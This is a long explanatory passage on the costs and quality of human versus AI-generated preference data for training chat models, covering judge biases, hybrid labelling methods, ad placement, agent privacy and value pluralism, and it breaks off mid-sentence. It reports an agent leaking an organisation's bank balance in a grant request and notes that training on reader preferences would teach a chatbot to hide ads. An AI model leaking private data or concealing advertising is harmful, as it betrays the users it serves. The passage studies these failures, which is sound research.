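The AI-generated data came from a model with 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the best available. Because writing is such a small part of the cost, a generator a hundred times as expensive would raise the price of a helpfulness pair to only about 2.5 cents, and $1,000 would still buy about 40,000 pairs. Better replies might also raise the level at which the curve flattens. The weak generator therefore probably biases the comparison against AI data, and with a stronger one, human data could lose its lead on helpfulness at $13,000.

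The models being trained were also small, and Banerjee and colleagues used LoRA throughout. A much larger model could learn little from imitating an 8B generator, so its developer would need the better generator anyway.

### The judge and the old replies

Since gpt-oss-20b neither wrote nor labelled the training data, the most direct kind of preference leakage doesn't arise. It could still favour the style of AI-generated data for other reasons. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task:

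| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% | 60% |
| First researcher and the judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second researcher and the judge | 76% | 66% |

With 50 comparisons, each figure could be off by 11 to 14 points. On summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.21), so their ratings were a weak standard for testing the judge. The check also compared trained models with the reference replies, so it can't show whether the judge treats human-trained and AI-trained models alike.

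The instructions may have helped the AI-labelled data on summaries. Qwen3 32B labelled the training pairs for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and gpt-oss-20b judged the test summaries on the same three criteria, in similar words, plus conciseness and format. The test instructions gave no weight to whether a summary "reads like something a human would write".

Length is another possible cause. Banerjee and colleagues point out that models trained on human summaries wrote more than those trained on AI-generated ones, averaging 213 tokens against 92, but that average includes the low-budget models, which had hardly learned when to end a summary. A model trained on 10,000 human summaries of under 48 tokens each probably writes shorter summaries than one trained on AI-generated examples, and so includes less information. In the original TL;DR work, adjusting for length lowered the score of models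 trained on human feedback against the human-written summaries by about five points.

The reference replies for helpfulness were also weak. They come from Anthropic's 2022 models, and Olmo beat them 87.6% of the time. Two models that both win nearly 90% of the time may still differ a lot on harder questions. The test conversations are also shorter and simpler than HelpSteer3's, while the AI-generated training conversations imitate the test's format and length. This favours the AI-generated data on helpfulness, but not on summaries, where the human training data comes from the same source as the test.

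Together, these problems could plausibly change which kind of data is ahead at $13,000 on either task. They are much less likely to explain the summary results at $1,000, because no known bias of an AI judge is as large as the gap there. Llama stayed near zero with human data and reached 72% with AI-generated data that cost less.

People could settle the closer contests by comparing the best human-trained and AI-trained models directly. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 4,900 untied comparisons. At $1.30 each, these would cost roughly $6,400, about half the price of 10,000 human training examples.

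## Adding a little human data to a lot of AI-generated data

Banerjee and colleagues found little benefit in splitting a budget between human and AI-generated data, but they spent nearly all the money in their mixtures on human data. They left to future work whether a small amount of well-targeted human data could raise the level at which AI-generated data stops helping.

### 125 human examples in 5,000

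An early study, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), tested mixes of human and AI-generated data on two tasks other than chat. In both, a model reads a passage, then either decides whether it supports a claim (fact verification) or answers a question about it. People wrote the original claims, questions and answers in the study's eight datasets. Ashok and May gave GPT-3.5 a few of these as examples and had it write new ones from passages in the same datasets. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of equal size with different shares of human and AI examples.

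On almost every dataset, replacing human examples with AI-generated ones lowered performance only slightly until about 90% of the set was AI-generated. Replacing the last tenth lowered it much more. A model trained on 125 human examples and 4,875 AI-generated ones reliably beat a model trained on 5,000 AI-generated ones. The pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI-generated examples.

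Such a small share of human data may matter because it shows the model what people's questions and answers look like. GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and answers than people did and copied more of the passage's wording. The test sets were human-written, and the question-answering score measured word overlap with a human answer, so a model trained only on AI-generated answers could lose points for style alone. Answer style can't fully explain the decline, though, because it also appeared in fact verification, where the model only picks a label. The decline appeared even when the training and test examples came from different fact-verification datasets, so the model learned more from the human examples than the quirks of one dataset.

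But these tasks have a fixed format and mostly one right answer. Chat replies have neither, so there's no reason to expect the 2.5% figure to apply to them.

Ashok and May also estimated how many extra AI-generated examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They trained models on AI-generated sets of different sizes $x$ and fitted the curve

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x$$

to their scores $y$. They then added 200 human examples to a set and read off the curve how large a purely AI-generated set would need to be to reach the same score. Suppose the curve is $50 + 3\ln x$, so that 5,000 AI-generated examples give a score of 75.6. If 200 human examples raise this to 80, matching them takes about 22,000 AI-generated examples, or 17,000 more.

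| Dataset | Extra AI-generated examples needed (median) | Middle half of estimates | Per human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact verification) | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 | 1 |
| ROPES (questions) | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 | 30 |
| WANLI (fact verification) | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions) | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 | 185 |

The estimates vary so much partly because the curve is logarithmic. In the invented example, a score of 81 instead of 80 would raise the estimate from 17,000 to nearly 26,000. On FEVER, performance had already levelled off, so extra data of either kind made little difference.

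At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used for chat data, one human example costs about as much as 130 AI-generated ones. By the medians in the table, human examples would be worth that price only on FairyTaleQA. So a little human data can be very valuable per example but still poor value for money. The case for buying it is strongest when adding more AI-generated data no longer helps.

### Sending some comparisons to people

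When building preference data, a developer can keep the prompts and replies the same and choose only whether a human or an AI labels each pair of replies. HyPER ("hybrid preference router"), a method from Ai2, is used to choose by predicting which split between human and AI labels will produce the best reward model.

It needs a dataset in which every pair has both kinds of label. Ai2 built one called MultiPref, with over 10,000 pairs, each labelled by crowdworkers and by GPT-4. The method then has four steps:

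1. Describe each pair by features such as the length of the prompt, the similarity of the two replies, the complexity of the request and how much of a safety concern it raises.
2. Make many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on a different selection of pairs and GPT-4's labels on the rest. Train a reward model on each version and record its score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better reply.
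3. Fit a formula that predicts this score from the number of pairs of each kind that went to people.
4. For a new dataset, simulate many possible divisions of the work, predict the score of each without training anything, and use the best.

The formula is quadratic, so it can capture a benefit that shrinks and then reverses. Suppose the predicted score is $80 + 2h - 0.5h^2$, where $h$ is the number of long prompts that people label, in thousands. The score rises from 80 to 82 when people label 2,000 of them, then falls back to 80 at 4,000. The real formula combines many features like $h$.

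Ai2 reports that reward models trained on the chosen mixture of human and AI labels scored 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human version. The method also worked on datasets that weren't used to develop it, and Ai2 found a similar pattern on HelpSteer2, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaFarm.

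The gain was smaller, at 2% to 3%, in a more practical test called best-of-N, in which the reward model picks the best of several replies. One possible reason is that HyPER chooses the mixture based on its predicted RewardBench score, so that benchmark favors it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that raising RewardBench scores from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on other benchmarks.

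Beating both human-only and GPT-4-only data also doesn't prove that the choice of pairs matters. If people and GPT-4 make different mistakes, even a random mixture could beat both, because neither side's bias would affect the whole dataset.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with a moderate safety concern. Ai2 suggests that simple prompts don't need a human label, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model.

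To learn which pairs to send to people, Ai2 first had people label all of them. The method therefore saves human labeling only when a developer reuses the formula on later datasets, where most pairs are never sent to people.

### Human labels as examples for AI judges

Each human label in HyPER replaces one AI label, while in *Skywork-Reward-V2* human labels also influence millions of AI labels. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Models had written prompts or replies in nearly all of these pairs, and the developers wanted to find and correct the bad labels.

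AI models first wrote notes on a pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good reply would need, and how to judge this particular pair. Human annotators checked the notes for a small set of pairs and labelled them. The developers then repeated a loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
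2. Look for unchecked pairs that resemble those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several AI judges label these, after showing them up to eight similar pairs with human labels.
4. Add the new labels, along with further human ones, and start again.

The number of similar pairs to fetch in step 2 depends on $p$, the probability the reward model gives to the reply that people preferred:

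$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A mistake adds eight new pairs, a correct answer with low confidence ($p = 0.6$) adds four, and one with high confidence ($p = 0.95$) adds one. The AI judges therefore label the most new pairs where the reward model is weakest.

The human work stopped after about a million pairs, and the reward model checked the tens of millions that remained. A pair could stay if the reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the AI judges decided, again using human-labelled examples. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also checked the data. This left 26 million pairs.

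The best reward model trained on this data has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an earlier version of the project, checking the pairs mattered more than adding more of them. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data produced almost no improvement, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier best model.

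Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the final dataset. At the reported 10 to 70 cents each, they cost somewhere between $8,000 and $82,000. (The paper itself says only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.)

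### How much of the gain was human?

The developers tested the parts of the method separately in the first round of the loop. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score 0.9 points more than using AI judges without them.

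These figures seem to show that the human part did most of the work, but a further test complicates this. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written notes | 72.1 |
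| The same, plus search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

People working without help added 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference the developers found between the three sets before this test began. Most of the gain came when people could look up facts, have an AI assistant run code, and follow notes written for each pair. Neither people nor AI judges achieved much alone, so the result is better evidence for combining them than for human judgment by itself.

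The developers also had different combinations relabel pairs that already had verified human labels, and measured how often the new label matched:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

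People without tools beat AI judges by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. But the verified labels came from people using AI tools, so the comparison favours methods that combine people and AI.

The annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. About three quarters of the pairs in the loop were objective, so the method has been tested most thoroughly on questions with a right answer, which is also what the benchmarks mostly measure. The early rounds used AI judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost kept the developers from running fully automatic curation at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time. Today's judges might gain more than 0.1 points on their own.

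### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

Human labels can also be used to measure how wrong the AI labels are. Suppose an AI judge compares a long reply with a short one for 10,000 prompts and prefers the long one 70% of the time. People and the judge both label another 500 such pairs. The judge chooses the long reply in 72% of them and people choose it in 60%, so the judge overrates length by 12 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 70% gives an estimate that people would choose the long reply for $70 - 12 = 58$% of the 10,000 prompts.

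Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference for the long reply means its reward is 0.85 higher, while a 58% preference means it is only 0.32 higher. Without the correction, training would reward the chat model much more for padding its replies.

Correcting the judge's figure with the human labels can give a more precise estimate than using the 60% from the human labels alone. With 500 labels, that 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the judge and the people disagree on 16% of pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, as good as about 770 human labels alone. The extra precision comes from the judge's 10,000 verdicts, and the human labels remove the judge's bias. Once the two disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, the correction in this example adds so much noise that the plain human figure is better.

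Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea, which has a long history in survey statistics, to DPO. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss for one pair, given a label. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled pairs}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

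where $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of pairs in the two sets. The judge also labels the human set, so each of those pairs has both labels. Where they agree, the bracket is zero and the pair has no effect on the correction. Where they disagree, the second sum pushes the model away from the judge's choice and towards the human one. The weight $w$ matters when the replies in the two sets come from different models. It gives more influence to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones.

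Simply pooling human and AI labels doesn't correct the AI judge's biases. With 500 human labels among 10,000 AI ones, the combined labels would still favor longer responses almost as strongly as the judge does.

Xia and colleagues tested the method with deliberately biased judges. For summaries of Reddit posts, they made a small Qwen model favour longer summaries, so that it agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% of pairs. They then compared ordinary DPO on the pooled labels with the corrected version, using 14,764 prompts and different shares of trusted labels:

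| Share of trusted labels | Ordinary DPO, Haiku judging | Corrected DPO, Haiku judging | Ordinary DPO, GPT judging | Corrected DPO, GPT judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |
| 100% | 81.6% | – | 77.2% | – |

*(Win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, each with a margin of about 1.1 or 1.2 points.)*

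The corrected version with 10% trusted labels did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%. With 5%, or about 740 labels, GPT's evaluation showed no clear gain.

Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels in place of human annotators. It was also one of the two judges, so the Haiku columns make the method look better than the other judge's columns do. The experiment shows that the method can pull a model towards one set of preferences when most labels reflect another. It didn't test whether a few hundred labels from real people would work as well, given that people disagree with one another far more than a single model disagrees with itself.

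The main comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the trusted labels. In the length example, using a judge that disagreed with people on 37% of pairs, as this one did with Haiku, would have made the estimate worse than using no judge at all. Training a model is more complicated than estimating one percentage, but without that comparison it's hard to tell whether the biased AI labels helped.

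### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

A small set of human labels can also train a small labelling model. The confidence-weighted method described earlier used tens of thousands of human labels for this on its largest dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 or fewer in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*.

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, tend to differ slightly between replies that people prefer and replies they reject, even in a base model. In the study, a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the activations, learned this difference from 500 labelled pairs and then labelled 50,000 more for preference training.

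On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the probe matched the human label 57% to 62% of the time, which is close to how often human annotators agreed with one another on such pairs (about 63%). When Galatolo and Beloucif asked five language models with up to 14 billion parameters to label the pairs directly, none did better than chance, so the models' activations contained useful information that their answers didn't reflect.

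Training on the probe's 50,000 labels consistently gave a better model than training directly on the 500 human ones. Longer training could explain part of that advantage, since one pass through the probe's labels covers a hundred times as many examples. An AI judge also made the final comparisons.

### Does it matter which pairs people see?

Several of these methods worked without carefully chosen examples. Ashok and May kept some of the original human examples, and Xia and colleagues took their trusted pairs from existing datasets. Careful selection therefore can't be the only reason these methods worked and the mixtures in the budget experiment didn't.

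The amount of human data doesn't explain it either. Human examples made up between 13% and 44% of those helpfulness mixtures, a range in which Ashok and May's results hardly changed. A likelier explanation is the mismatch between the human and AI-generated datasets that Banerjee and colleagues pooled. In HyPER, people and GPT-4 label the same pairs, so using a human label changes only the verdict. In Skywork's method and the statistical correction, the human labels change what the model learns from the AI labels, whereas pooling leaves the AI labels unchanged.

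People can correct more of an AI judge's errors with the same number of labels if they relabel the pairs it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the judge has labelled 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are hard. It is wrong on 40% of the hard pairs and 10% of the easy ones, which makes 160 errors. If people relabel 200 random pairs and are always right, they fix 32 errors on average. If they relabel the 200 hard pairs instead, they fix 80.

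Two other projects use this kind of selection. *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for generated video with sound, uses AI labels for easy pairs and human labels for 9,146 hard ones, where the clips are similar in quality. In an earlier trial with 200 hard pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time. *RLTHF* (2025) has an AI model label everything, trains a reward model on those labels, and uses the distribution of the reward model's scores to find pairs that people should check. It reports reaching the quality of fully human-labelled data while removing most of the human work.

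But people aren't always right about hard pairs. If they are right on 75% of them, relabelling the 200 hard pairs removes 30 errors instead of 80, and if they are right on only 60%, it removes none. This fits Ai2's finding that moderately complex prompts gained most from human labels. It may also explain why tools helped Skywork's annotators so much, since people who can run the code or look up the fact are right about more of the hard pairs. The best pairs to send to people are the ones where they are most likely to correct the judge, and these may not be the hardest.

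A direct test would train one chat model with human labels on random pairs and another with the same number of human labels on chosen pairs, then have people compare the two models. HyPER comes closest, but its results are for reward models.

Labeling only the hard pairs also biases the estimate of the judge's error rate. In the example above, the judge is wrong on 16% of all pairs, but the developer would estimate 40% and overcorrect. Statisticians solve this by sampling at random with known, unequal probabilities. The developer could send people each hard pair with a probability of 80% and each easy one with a probability of 5%, again about 200 labels in total. If each labeled hard pair then counts 1.25 times and each labeled easy one 20 times, the estimate averages 16%.

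The drawback is that about 40 easy pairs now stand for 800, so one unusual label can shift the result noticeably. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out which probabilities give the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. In their setting, people can either supply the true answer or, more cheaply, say which of two AI answers is closer to it. They tested the method by estimating how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, not by training a chat model. The method needs some fully labelled examples before it can set the probabilities, so a developer would have to label a first batch without knowing which pairs are most worth labelling.

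## Subjects on which AI judges do not reproduce human preferences

An AI judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still fail to match their preferences on a whole subject. For example, a judge might match human verdicts 80% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up 95% of a dataset, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the other 5%, which concern advertising. Its overall agreement would be 78.5%, and readers could not tell from that figure alone that the judge fails on advertising.

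AI judges may fail to reproduce a human preference because the norm is too new for them to have read much about it, or because people disagree and no single verdict can represent them. The preference may also depend on the experience of reading. For example, an interruption in the middle of an answer annoys a person reading it, but a model has to infer that annoyance from what people have written. Experiments so far have not distinguished between these plausible explanations.

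### Advertisements in chatbot answers

OpenAI announced tests of advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, so people have had little time to form habits or write about them. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where people want such an ad to appear. It matched each of 258 WildChat conversations with an ad and placed the ad before the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it, leaving the answer itself unchanged.

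Four positions make six pairs, and each pair came both with the ad marked as sponsored and without a label. Annotators answered six questions about every pair, such as which version read more smoothly, which ad was easier to notice and which version they preferred overall. They could also call a tie. The study collected 18,576 human judgments.

Ai and colleagues had eight frontier models and a small one, Qwen3 8B, predict these judgments. They then trained Qwen3 8B with DPO on the judgments for 80% of the conversations and tested every judge on the rest.

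| Judge | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Eight frontier models | 44.0% to 48.1% | 46.2% to 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on human judgments | 50.5% | 55.8% |

*(Share of human answers predicted correctly, out of three options.)*

The weakest judge became the best, with a statistically significant lead over each frontier model. All the scores are low, though. Based on the published figures, people seem to have chosen each version about 40% of the time and called a tie the rest of the time, so a judge that always answered "Version B" would have scored about 40%.

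The small model learned in large part to recognise when people see no difference between two versions. Without labels on the ads, it recognised 53% of the ties, while GPT-5.4 recognised 3%. When the annotator preferred one version, GPT-5.4 picked it about 60% of the time and the small model about 56%. The small model's whole lead over GPT-5.4 therefore comes from ties, but it also beat the other seven on the pairs where the annotator had a preference.

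When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions, the frontier judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and even the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time. The judges also shared a preference that people didn't have, so position bias doesn't fully explain their verdicts.

To measure this, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties. Leaving out a small correction for order, the probability that position $A$ beats position $B$ is

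$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B + \nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}}$$

where $v$ is a position's strength and $\nu$ reflects how often people call a tie. The four strengths add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if nobody cared. When the ad carried a label, people preferred it after the answer (0.36) to late in the answer (0.25). Without a label the order reversed, with 0.28 for the end and 0.35 for the late position. Seven of the eight models put the end first in both cases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.85 with a label and 0.69 without one. In pairs without a tie, a labelled ad at the end would beat one at the front 67% of the time for people and 94% for Claude.

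The AI judges seem to apply a sensible rule, that ads belong after the answer, whereas people respond to how the text reads. But human preference isn't obviously a good target here. Readers liked an unlabelled ad most in the position where they found it hardest to notice, so a chatbot trained on those choices would learn to hide its ads.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Each question about each pair has only one human answer, so the test can't show how well a second person would have predicted that answer. The trained model learned from the same group of annotators who supplied the test answers. (The paper puts their number at 12 in one place and about 30 in another.) The frontier judges were prompted to answer at once, without reasoning step by step.

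### What an agent may reveal

Agents with access to a user's email and bank records raise new privacy problems. In one scenario from *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), an agent must write to a foundation to request a $12,500 grant for an organisation, using budget figures from the bank. GPT-5.5 wrote a good request but also included the organisation's checking balance. A ban on mentioning money would have prevented this leak, but it would also have made the request impossible to write.

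Models generated 1,350 such scenarios, each with two candidate messages. For each message, people recruited through Prolific marked whether it leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. They also chose the better message and explained their choice in writing. In all, 599 people supplied 3,516 annotations.

Tamber and colleagues turned the annotations into a reward in two ways. In one, an AI judge uses them during training. The agent writes four new messages for a scenario, and the judge gets the two old messages with everything the annotators said about them. It then compares each pair of new messages in both orders, on a scale from −2 to +2. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three. The judge is a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, so the knowledge doesn't come from a stronger model.

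The other way is to train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences and leak labels, then use it to score new messages without any annotations. The researchers' three small models predicted the preferred message 43% to 52% of the time before this training and 77% to 83% afterwards.

A third reward, from earlier work, checks without human judgment whether a message contains strings from lists of required and forbidden details.

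| Reward used in training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Matching strings | 24.1% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on annotations | 25.8% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the annotations | 27.3% | 28.1% | 32.6% |

*(Share of messages in 200 new scenarios that neither leaked anything nor left out anything important.)*

The judge with annotations did best for every model, but with 200 scenarios, a lead of two or three points could be chance. Its lead over string matching is large only for Nemotron. The string-matching version was also trained on different scenarios, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

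A cleaner comparison is between the same untrained judge with and without the human annotations. Without them, the judge's rewards left the agents worse than before training, but with them, its rewards were the best in the study. This is strong evidence that the annotations mattered, at least for judges this small.

Annotators marked too few omissions to train the reward model to detect missing information. Agents trained with this reward model tended to protect privacy by leaving out more of what the task required.

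Only AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the final messages. Their prompts included human annotations of other messages for the same scenario. This setup may favour agents trained by a similar judge. Annotators saw a pair of messages only if all three AI judges used for selection found a leak in at least one message and most of them agreed on which was better. The dataset therefore leaves out many cases that are difficult for AI judges and can't be used to measure how often they fail.

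### When people want different replies

Two annotators in the privacy study agreed on whether there was a leak 78% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but people also differ in what they consider private. Where they do, an AI judge that reproduces the majority view still doesn't reflect what everyone else considers private.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of such differences, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. Most sets included replies that reflected opposite values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or individual self-expression versus economic and physical security. One reply was balanced, and another was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary answer.

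People varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

That figure shows that the models' answers were much more alike than the choices people made. It doesn't mean the other 59% disliked the models' answers, because many people's scores were near the middle, just outside the models' range, and the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer.

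Annotators can only choose among the replies they are shown, which limits what human labels can teach. Some people who write that they are struggling with a loss, for example, would want a reply that draws on their faith. But four replies sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods had trouble learning these values from such data, even when the replies came from 21 different models.

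Ordinary RLHF can also erase differences that the labels do record. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply and 40% a religious one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the secular reply's reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the frozen copy gives both replies equally often, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the secular one more often by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

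With $\beta$ at 1, the model keeps the 60–40 split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the secular reply becomes 58 times as likely as the religious one. An AI judge that always sides with the majority would widen this gap, but replacing it with people isn't enough unless the developer also records who preferred what and uses that information, for example to personalise replies. Meta's Community Alignment dataset helps developers do this because it contains 233,319 comparisons, many of them by the same annotators across several conversations.

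In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined how AI judges perform when people disagree. They collected 25 human verdicts on each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, and 25 human ratings of each of 750 single replies. They then used rank correlation to compare these with the scores of reward models and AI judges.

| Replies | Tülu 3 reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
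| All 500 pairs | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| The 300 pairs that people found most similar in quality | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| All 750 single replies | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| The 120 that people disagreed about most | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Agreement fell in each case, though not by much for GPT-4o, and part of the fall is unavoidable. If the true quality of the replies has a spread of $\tau$ and individual ratings scatter around it with a spread of $\sigma$, the average ratings of two panels of $m$ people correlate at

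$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}$$

With 25 people per panel and $\sigma = 1$, the correlation between two human panels is 0.90 when $\tau = 0.6$, but 0.36 among replies of similar quality, where $\tau = 0.15$. A second human panel would therefore also agree much less with the first on such replies. The judges' low overall figures are better evidence against them than the drop on similar replies, although both judges date from 2024.

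AI judges don't reliably predict where people will disagree, either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's possible scores with the spread of human verdicts. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons, the two were weakly correlated at best. On HelpSteer2 data, they were weakly correlated for helpfulness and correctness, and uncorrelated for complexity and verbosity. A developer who sends human raters only the pairs where the judge's scores are widely spread will therefore miss many pairs that people disagree on.

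### How alike model replies are

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much models repeat themselves and one another. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored the similarity of each pair of replies, where 1 means identical in meaning. The average similarity between replies from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between replies from different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

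The paper compares these numbers with scores for unrelated replies to different requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison exaggerates the convergence, because any two sensible answers to the same request have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The convergence is real, but two to three times the expected rate is much less striking than the first comparison suggests.

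When asked to write a metaphor involving time, 43 of the original models used a river in 90% of their 2,150 replies. People might do the same, since the image is ancient, but neither paper has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers and gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

### Better prompts, personas and stronger judges

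One could object that these findings reflect careless prompting and last year's models. That is largely true of the findings on the variety of replies. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" at once. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on these replies then learned the different values better under every training method tested, and one model prompted this way produced better data than 21 models sampled separately.

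Rewording a prompt has less effect when it asks only for originality. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, the best rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Prompts that widen the choice of replies still don't show which people would prefer which reply. In Meta's study, GPT-4o could tell which of two replies better fitted a stated value 80% to 91% of the time, so an AI judge can apply a preference that someone has spelled out. With a persona, the model must also guess what a religious Brazilian or a cautious accountant would prefer. Personas are the remedy with the least evidence. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators imitated the inconsistency of crowdworkers, not the views of any particular group.

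Adding people's annotations to the prompt helped the privacy judges, raising agreement among four frontier judges about leaks from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71. Tamber and colleagues also carefully labelled 60 messages themselves. The judges' average agreement with these labels was a kappa of 0.45 without annotations and 0.54 when they saw annotations of the other message in the pair. The crowd's majority verdict agreed more closely with the labels, at 0.62.

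GPT-5.5, the strongest judge, had less to gain from the annotations. It scored 0.59 without them, close to the crowd, and 0.67 with them. Sixty messages are too few to rank judges precisely, but on this subject a better model seems to close much of the gap. Using a better model as the agent also helped more than the annotations did. GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable messages in 63% of scenarios with no special training, and in 71% when told to be careful about privacy, about twice the rate of the best small agent trained on human notes. The researchers didn't train a frontier agent on the annotations, so it is unknown how much the annotations would help one.

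The gap between AI judges and people looks harder to close in advertising. The frontier judges in LLMAdBench came from eight companies and scored within about four points of one another, and pooling their votes barely raised the score. But they had no human examples and no room to reason, while the small model had thousands of examples. The obvious next test is to show a frontier judge a few dozen human verdicts and let it reason. If that closed the gap, developers would still need human judgments of ads, but far fewer of them.

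## Human editing and literary prose

An edit shows which version of a text a person prefers, as a preference label does, but it also shows what was wrong with the original and what the person would have written instead. Translators, doctors and users of writing assistants edit AI drafts in their ordinary work, so developers can often collect edits without paying for them.

### One edit, three kinds of training data

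In a fiction example from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), a model wrote about a woman in her mother's kitchen, where the realization that she was alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket". A professional writer marked this as a cliché and replaced it with "This time, though, she was alone. Her mother would never come back."

The simplest use of this edit is as an SFT target. The training example pairs the original request with the edited paragraph, so the data no longer includes the blanket.

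The developer can also make a preference pair, with the edited paragraph as the winner $y_w$ and the draft as the loser $y_l$. DPO then compares $\log \rho(y_w)$ with $\log \rho(y_l)$, and each of these is a sum over tokens:

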